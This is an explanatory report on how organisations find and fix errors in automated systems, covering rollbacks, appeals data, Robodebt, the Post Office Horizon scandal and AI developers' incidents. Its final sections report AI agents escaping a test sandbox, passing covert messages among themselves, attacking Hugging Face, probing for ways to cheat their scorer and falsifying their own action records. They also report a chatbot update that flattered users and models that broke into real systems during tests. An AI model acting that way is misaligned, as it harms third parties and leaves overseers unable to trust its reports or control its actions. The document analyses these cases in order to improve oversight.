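Limits on activity don't catch errors that accumulate slowly. Suppose a benefits program normally stops 40 payments a day, and the agency has set it to shut down if it stops more than 200 in a day. A new fault wrongly stops five extra payments a day. The daily total stays far below the limit, so the program keeps running, and after two years the fault has wrongly stopped about 3,650 payments. Random checks are a better way to find such a fault sooner.

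### Going back to the earlier version

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version after a faulty change. It stops errors sooner because staff don't have to find the fault before restoring a version that worked. Sometimes it also repairs the damage. For example, owners of cloud computers could restore a whole machine from a copy saved before 04:09 on 19 July, although they would lose any work saved after that copy.

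CrowdStrike and Knight both tried a rollback. CrowdStrike's prevented new crashes but did not restore most of the computers that were already down. Knight's made the problem worse because the earlier version still contained Power Peg, which had lost its counter, and the flag that activated it was in use again. A version that worked last month may fail today if the data, the orders or the programs around it have changed.

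A company can reduce this risk by testing the rollback along with the release. Knight could have put the old code back on a test server and sent it one of the new flagged orders. Before the failure, nobody there had reason to spend an afternoon on that test. CrowdStrike included rollback testing in its list of improvements in July 2024.

### Practising the shutdown

Somebody also has to be willing to stop the system. If a named person has a written rule for shutting it down and has practised following it, less time passes between noticing a problem and stopping it. At Knight, the rule might have been to disconnect SMARS if nobody could explain a large position within two minutes. At the firm's average rate of loss, those two minutes would have cost about $20 million.

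People hesitate to shut a system down because a needless shutdown has a visible cost that they will have to answer for, but that cost is often small compared with the cost of waiting. Waiting another ten minutes during a real fault cost Knight about $102 million. If disconnecting SMARS needlessly would have cost $1 million in lost business, disconnecting was the better choice as long as there was at least a 1% chance that the fault was real. Few people could work this out under pressure, so an organisation should do it beforehand and write down the answer.

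A rule that names a person to shut the system down fails if that person is asleep, or if stopping the system is dangerous. For example, a bank that switches off its fraud software during a false alarm lets thieves through until it switches the software back on.

Rehearsals carry their own risks. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Princeton University Press's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives a far worse example from Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow argued that precautions make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident.

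Knight's response to the 2011 loss was narrow. It restricted the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of test data to a list. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Part of another trading group already had an automatic shutdown that triggered when losses passed a limit, so Knight knew about the safeguard it needed but had not added it to the program that sent orders to the market.

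### When an action cannot be undone

None of Knight's options would have cancelled a trade once another investor had accepted it. AI agents can also take actions that may be impossible to undo, such as sending letters, paying bills or deleting files. Knight's and CrowdStrike's systems followed fixed rules, so their failures are only a partial guide to agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

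Suppose an agency's agent wrongly closes 20 benefit claims a minute and emails each claimant. Staff notice after 30 minutes and take another five to stop it. By then the agent has told 700 people they will get no money. The agency can restore yesterday's version of the agent and reopen the claims, but it cannot unsend the emails, and some people may already have borrowed money for the rent.

The agency could instead hold each email for an hour before sending it. If staff noticed the fault after 30 minutes, they could delete every wrong email before it went out. The hour is a buffer in Perrow's sense, like the clerk's tray, but somebody has to design it in. It works only if somebody checks the queue during that hour, and Knight's 97 emails show how easily people can ignore a stream of messages. A delay also doesn't suit some tasks, such as blocking a stolen bank card.

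A cap on irreversible actions limits the damage agents can do while nobody is monitoring them. If each agent may delete at most 20 files an hour without approval, one faulty agent cannot do much harm. But 50 agents with the same fault could delete 1,000 files an hour without any of them exceeding its cap. An organisation with many agents also needs a cap on their total activity. Some of Knight's trading groups had their own limits, but the firm as a whole had no limit that could stop the orders.

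A trial on a few cases can easily miss a rare, irreversible mistake. If an agent deletes something important once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it will complete a trial of 1,000 tasks without doing so. If people had to approve every action, they would tire and soon approve without reading. It makes more sense to let the agent draft, sort and search freely, and to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

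## Do complaints and appeals lead organisations to correct their systems?

When software makes a wrong decision about someone, that person is often the first to know. A benefit claimant knows whether she worked in March, while the agency may have only her tax record for the year. Complaints can therefore help an organisation find faults in its system, as at F-Secure, where customers' reports led analysts to faulty rules. But an organisation can also treat each complaint as an isolated problem and correct the decision without changing the system.

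### The case for appeals

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that people need accessible ways to contest automated decisions because better software will not prevent every error. Adding training data does little for people with a very rare combination of characteristics, since a dataset a hundred times larger may contain only one more example of that combination. Organisations therefore have to correct some errors after they have affected people.

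The proposals draw on how public offices handle their own mistakes. Whoever reviews an appeal should have no stake in the original decision, which may rule out the same official, developers or model. The organisation should decide in advance what it will do for people it wrongs, such as compensating them for lost income. It should also explain their rights in plain language.

People cannot argue against a decision unless they know where it went wrong. Alkhatib and Bernstein discuss YouTube, which uses software to decide which videos can earn advertising income. If the software classifies a video about gender identity as sexual content, YouTube could show the video's creator a few videos that the software rates as similar, and she could then explain how hers differs. YouTube would also learn about a distinction that its software had failed to make.

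Alkhatib and Bernstein did not test this idea, and they accept that it may be impractical. In welfare or criminal justice, for example, the similar cases would contain other people's private information. Their paper makes a good argument for offering appeals, but it is theoretical and cannot show how often appeals lead organisations to change a system.

### What does a reversal rate measure?

Organisations often report the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 800 of them wrong. Forty people appeal against wrong decisions and 92 against correct ones. Of these 132 appeals, 30 succeed, all against wrong decisions.

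The reversal rate is 30 out of 132, or 23%, although the error rate is only 8%. The agency has corrected 30 of its 800 errors, less than 4%. Because the reversal rate depends so much on who appeals, we cannot conclude from it that nearly a quarter of all decisions are wrong, or that the system is sound because 77% of appeals fail.

The table keeps the same 800 errors and changes only how hard it is to appeal.

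| How people appeal (invented numbers) | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long form and a fee | 10 | 2 | 9 | 75% | 1% |
| A short form | 40 | 92 | 30 | 23% | 4% |
| One phone call | 400 | 1,600 | 300 | 15% | 38% |

An agency that replaced the short form with a phone call would correct ten times as many errors, but its reversal rate would fall. The rate would also fall if the software improved or the reviewers became stricter, so a change in the rate is hard to interpret without knowing its cause.

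To estimate the error rate, the agency again needs a random sample, which has to include decisions that nobody appealed.

Appeals are more useful for finding the causes of errors. If 20 of 30 decisions reversed on appeal concern people who changed jobs during the year, the agency can check everyone else who changed jobs and may find hundreds of similar errors.

### Reversals on online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced a large amount of data on appeals. Under the act, online platforms above a certain size must give users a reason for removing a post, closing an account or cutting off advertising income. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. According to the European Commission,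 platforms have reversed roughly three in ten of the decisions that users challenged.

This shows that the complaint systems are more than a formality, but it does not mean that three in ten moderation decisions are wrong. Few people complain about a deleted joke, while someone who earns a living from an account will try to get it back. Comparisons between platforms can also mislead, because a platform that hides its complaint form may have a higher reversal rate than one with a complaint button, even if both moderate equally well.

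The act also requires platforms to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A figure based on a random sample of a platform's decisions would measure the software much better than the reversal rate does.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, developed it in 2014 and 2015, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme started and why it lasted.

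A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. The scheme's program divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

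| Each fortnight | While she works | While she claims benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Income she earns | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she receives | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | No claim | A$50 |

The program would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owed A$5,850, though she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about this in 2017. He told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*) that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

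The average could still help staff decide which cases to investigate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, officials had previously used it this way, examining the 20,000 most extreme cases and looking for other evidence before telling anyone that they owed money. Under Robodebt, the discrepancy alone counted as evidence of a debt.

*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (2021), a study of the scheme by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, reports that DHS expected to make 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as in a year under the manual process. Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from up to seven years earlier. Unlike Centrelink, they had no legal power to demand payslips from employers. The letters did not include the helpline number. If someone failed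 to answer in time, the department could deduct the debt from their benefit or pass it to a debt collector.

### Five years of warnings

Officials had doubts before the robodebt scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was concerned in 2014 about the lack of testing. That November, DSS received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

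The proposal given to the ministers who approved the scheme in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle to it, according to the Royal Commission's finding quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

After the letters went out, large numbers of recipients contacted the department. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote a union submission in which one employee reported hearing nothing about the scheme until it was on television and complaints started to arrive. Staff often could not explain a debt, were not always allowed to correct an error they could see, and were told to send people back to the website.

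By the end of 2016 many people were publicly criticising the scheme, and some suggested it was unlawful. DHS paused it in January 2017 and improved how it dealt with recipients. Meanwhile the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that DSS did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice at a meeting on 16 January. When DSS later supplied the advice, it falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it.

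People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 decisions in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but without considering the relevant law.

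The tribunal therefore rejected the method in 79% of these 545 cases. This rate also depends on who appealed, so it cannot show how many of the scheme's debts were wrong. But Carney objected to the method itself, and if he was right, his objection applied to everyone whose debt was based on an average. A single ruling was enough reason for the department to ask whether it could keep using the method.

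DHS accepted the rulings for the people who had won but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions, so recipients preparing their own appeals could not easily learn that hundreds of others had already won.

The rulings did not reach everyone in the department who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews of DHS decisions admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme.

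Carney's term at the tribunal ended in September 2017, which left him free to criticise the scheme publicly. His 2018 article and another tribunal decision led DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm produced draft advice that the averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its chief legal advisers, told it that aspects of the method did not comply with the law. About a week later, the Federal Court ruled against the scheme.

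### Why did the scheme continue?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the scheme's long life to four mechanisms. Ministers and senior managers began with the narrow aim of saving money and cracking down on what they called welfare fraud. The department's risk plan covered the danger of having too few resources but not the danger to recipients. The department then transferred decisions from staff to a program that could not handle irregular incomes, which left few people able to notice or correct its errors. The leadership dismissed the complaints that followed. Only outside action by activists, lawyers and eventually the courts ended the scheme.

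The third mechanism, the dismissal of complaints, is the most important for error correction. By the end of 2018, DHS was claiming about A$865 million in savings from its income data-matching measures. Some people paid debts they did not believe they owed because challenging them was too difficult or stressful. Each wrong debt that someone paid therefore improved the department's main figures, whereas F-Secure risked losing customers when it blocked a safe website.

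DHS responded to criticism between 2017 and 2019 by rewriting its letters, improving the website, giving staff more freedom to help and sending some complex cases to people. These changes probably made the process easier for recipients. But the department kept averaging incomes and asking recipients to disprove the result, the two features that produced the false debts.

The study relies on 114 public documents. The researchers finished it before the Royal Commission and had no access to the ministers and managers whose thinking they describe. They attribute much of the leadership's behaviour to short-sightedness and to escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project rather than admit a mistake. That explanation now seems too charitable to some of the people involved. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*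 (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 cleared four of them of corruption and found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Their deception explains how the scheme passed two of its most important reviews, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues better explain why so many other people let it continue.

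### What did it cost?

Estimates of the number of people affected by the Robodebt scheme vary because they measure different things. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that the Australian government sent debt notices worth A$2 billion to 700,000 people between July 2016 and October 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) refers to more than 500,000 victims. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people for 470,000 debts.

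A class action, in which many people sue together, ended in a settlement the same year. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues value the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but much of that was refunds of people's own money, and the figure also includes interest and legal fees. After lawyers challenged the settlement with evidence from the Royal Commission, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

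Money cannot make up for all the harm. A parliamentary committee received evidence of at least two suicides connected with the scheme, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

Much of this was avoidable even after the scheme had started. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that officials targeted most of the affected people after early 2017, when the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent. The governing party had opposed the scheme, but the response cites evidence given to the Royal Commission. If DHS had used its pause in January 2017 to settle whether the scheme was legal, most of the people affected might never have received a letter.

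Nobody has gone to prison. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer its two findings to prosecutors, because important admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system now run by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Faults in Horizon could make money appear missing when it was not. More than 900 sub-postmasters and others were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that used Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

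Fujitsu's engineers kept records of faults. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had given about 60 branches wrong balances. Notes of the discussion include a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. The Post Office still insisted that the system was reliable, and many sub-postmasters who reported unexplained shortfalls were told that nobody else had the problem.

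In 2019, in a case brought by 555 people, the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". It also found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

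As with Robodebt, the Post Office treated a figure from its software as proof of a debt and expected an individual to disprove it. Sub-postmasters were in an even weaker position than benefit recipients, who could at least look for old payslips, because they usually had no access to the records that would have revealed a fault in Horizon.

### Not knowing and not acting

An organisation that does not know about an error needs better ways to find it, but more information may change nothing if the organisation already knows and carries on. Both problems occurred in Robodebt. In some cases, somebody knew about an error but the people who needed to know did not.

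| What went wrong | Example from Robodebt | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the error | DHS told the Ombudsman that it had not modelled how many debts would be too high | Checking a random sample of debts against payslips |
| The knowledge did not reach the right people | The head of internal reviews had not read a key ruling | A duty to send important rulings to senior officials |
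| People with authority had a warning and did not act on it | DSS left the 2018 legal advice in draft | Review by a body that the department could not ignore or mislead |

The article in MIT Sloan Management Review argues that testing the program, involving people at important points and regularly checking a sample of the demands would very likely have prevented the scandal. Such checks would certainly have revealed false debts. But the departments received a legal objection before the scheme started and hundreds of adverse rulings while it ran, so another internal report probably would not have stopped it.

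Officials can also benefit from not knowing about a problem. If they leave legal advice in draft, they can later say that there was no final advice, and if they never order a count of false debts, they cannot be asked about the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that a department should either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it decided not to. Officials could still make a bad decision, but one of them would have to take responsibility for it in writing.

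### What makes a complaint change a system?

Combining cases helped in both scandals. The debts that the Australian government refunded averaged about A$1,500, so for few people would it have made sense to pay a lawyer to fight one. A claim on behalf of thousands is worth a lawyer's time and is much harder for an organisation to settle quietly. Combined complaints are also stronger evidence. One sub-postmaster with a shortfall may be careless or dishonest, but when several hundred describe the same unexplained losses, a software fault is a far more likely explanation.

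Court action is a slow and expensive way to pool complaints. Most of the £58 million that the Post Office paid to settle the sub-postmasters' case in 2019 went on legal and funding costs. An agency could pool complaints itself by recording the cause of every successful appeal and requiring a search for similar cases once a set number, perhaps five, have the same cause.

Published rulings let people discover that others have the same problem. Carney's private decisions did not stop the scheme, but his public article led DSS to seek the advice that it then left in draft. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier rulings on social security that reach significant legal conclusions, and making the rules behind automated decisions available to outside experts. It also wanted Services Australia (formerly DHS) to identify tribunal cases that raise wider questions and alert senior officials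 to them. Publication would not have forced DHS to obey the rulings, but it would have made it harder to claim that the system was working.

A pause in enforcement stops the harm from growing while the agency investigates. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia not recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. This also gives the agency a reason to answer quickly, because it gets no money until it does. It would need to be quick anyway, because some people who do owe money will dispute their debts to gain time. The agency also has to investigate the right question during the pause. In January 2017 DHS used its pause to improve the service and left the averaging in place.

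The burden of proof determines what happens to people who never complain. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people about possible debts, of whom 300 owe money and 700 do not. In each group, 60% reply with enough evidence to settle the matter. Of the 400 who do not reply, 280 owe nothing. If silence counts as agreement, the agency will collect 280 false debts, and these will not appear in its appeal figures.

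If the agency has to prove each debt, it must ask employers for the payslips of those 400 people. If it has time to check only 100 of them, chosen at random, it will find about 30 real debts and leave about 90 others uncollected, but it will not charge anyone who owes nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs an uncollected debt against a false one, but the government can usually afford to lose a real debt more easily than a person living on benefits can afford to pay a false one.

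In November 2019, when the Australian Government was about to lose in court over the Robodebt scheme, it made Centrelink responsible again for proving debts. The government later accepted all 56 recommendations it counted in the Royal Commission's report, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman are now in place. These reforms would make it harder to hide a legal problem from ministers or investigators, but they have not yet been tested on a scheme that a government favours and that brings in money.

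## How do AI developers find and correct errors in their own systems?

AI developers also depend on complaints. When OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, starts giving worse answers, many people can notice the same day. But they cannot see what a model does in a company's internal tests, where several of the most serious errors of 2026 happened.

### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. It praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

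OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the later stages of training, a model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several signals, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked like improvements, but together weakened the main signal, which had limited the flattery.

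Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, and had experienced staff try out the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of these staff said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discourage it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the rules have an entire section on the subject.

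OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the A/B test and the new training signal both measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident without fixing this problem. The testers' opinion was vague, but it deserved more weight than it seemed to because they were judging by a different standard.

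A company would release very little if it held back every update that made someone uneasy. But OpenAI could have asked the testers to pick out the answers that bothered them, then had other people judge those answers without knowing which version had produced them. That might have taken a few days, and it would have let the company measure what the testers had only felt.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them.

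OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the measured results were good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The promise about testers is the most important, because a new test for sycophancy will not catch the next unexpected behaviour. The best evidence that OpenAI has kept this promise would be a release it stopped because testers were uneasy, but it wrote its statement a week after the failure, too early to report one.

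### Three faults that the tests missed

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model, rather than to a change in the model itself.

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Someone whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

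The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code.

The third error affected how Claude chooses words. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the system sometimes lost the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for one type of chip. Like Knight Capital's engineers, they could not have discovered this by checking only the lines they were changing.

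Anthropic tests its models regularly and releases changes to a small group first, but this may not have been enough to detect that some requests were going to the wrong server. Suppose, using invented success rates, that Claude normally solves 80% of the tasks in a test, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the overall result falls by only 0.16 percentage points. When two versions each attempt n tasks, the difference between their results has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) from chance alone. For the drop to be twice the standard error, a common threshold, each version would have to attempt about 500,000 tasks. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the drop is 3.2 points and about 1,250 tasks are enough. The calculation assumes that the test tasks go through the same servers as users' requests. If they don't, the fault won't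 affect the test results.

Anthropic gives other reasons why the faults were hard to find. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it can pass a test despite making errors that annoy users. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

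Users complained about the faults weeks before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic always gets some complaints and could not at first tell these from the usual ones, so it did not open an investigation until late August. Its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the correction for the first fault reached Amazon's cloud service.

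Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without invading anyone's privacy.

### Did it happen again?

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from about six months later, involving Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and two related products. Users began complaining in early March 2026, and again neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

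There were again three causes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, because some users had found it too slow. Many users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. A bug instead cleared it repeatedly for the rest of the conversation, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made Claude's code worse.

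The mistake of 26 March got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees using the product. Many of those employees were using a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed Claude's reasoning hid the fault. Anthropic found the cause more than a week after the problem appeared.

The earlier faults were in the systems that run the model and the later ones were in a product built on top of it, so the later faults do not prove that Anthropic's promises of 2025 were empty. But its remedies again included broader tests and more gradual releases, which suggests that improving the tests in one part of a company does little for the other parts. Having more employees use exactly the same version as the public seems more promising, because they can report a fault in detail and show engineers the conversation.

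Anthropic also gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test is only weak evidence that a better automated reviewer would have prevented the problem, because it covered a single known fault and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms either model would have raised.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

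OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so that it can decide what safeguards they need. It runs the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that should have no way out, and switches off some of the usual safeguards to measure a model's full ability. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

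According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, the company had several earlier chances to notice:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although they were supposed to work separately. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the store became a message board.
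- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to a test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the route that the agents had used, and told the supplier about the weakness.

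The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet and started a new message board.

In early July, OpenAI's team repaired the damage and changed the system, which was a competent response to a software weakness. But agents were also attacking the company's systems to get round their restrictions, and closing one route did not address that. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that the message board existed or how important it was. Some of their colleagues had known about it since May but, as with Robodebt, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

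OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how serious this was. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have".

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

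OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 19 July its monitoring raised an alert for a separate reason: agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating this on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

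### A fault in the test

METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research were allowed to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

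Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had to exploit particular weaknesses in software, but the test's makers could not always establish whether those weaknesses could be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

A model that fails an impossible task gets the same score as one that fails a hard task, so nobody could have found the fault from the results alone. Somebody would have had to examine the tasks that no model ever solved. That would have taken little work compared with what followed, but until July an unsolvable task must have seemed harmless because it appeared only to lower a score.

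The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret answers without solving their tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and his co-authors conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack gained the agents nothing.

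OpenAI's training had probably made this behaviour more likely. When the company reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. Some had received high scores for it, so scoring meant to correct the model's mistakes was reinforcing them.

Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. F-Secure's analysts could trust their logs because the software that wrote them had no goal that deception would serve. An organisation that uses agents needs at least one record the agents cannot change.

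### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest breach dated from April.

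The models did not have to escape the test environment to reach real systems. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, the machines were connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that they were not. Claude therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the target was a fictional company with the same name as a real website. Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even after recognising that the system was real. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. In the third, a newer model broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

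Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting the search. The evidence had been in its own files for up to three months, and the company had lacked only a reason to look. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so no complaint would have prompted a search.

Anthropic describes its review as proactive. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Both descriptions are fair, since no victim forced Anthropic to search, but it did so only after a competitor had published an embarrassing failure. This is a good argument for publishing such failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real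 systems during tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, after the tests ended. As with an agency's random checks, a small sample can easily miss a very rare error. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six breaches (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. When a single case can do serious harm, it makes more sense to check every run automatically and have people examine those that are flagged.

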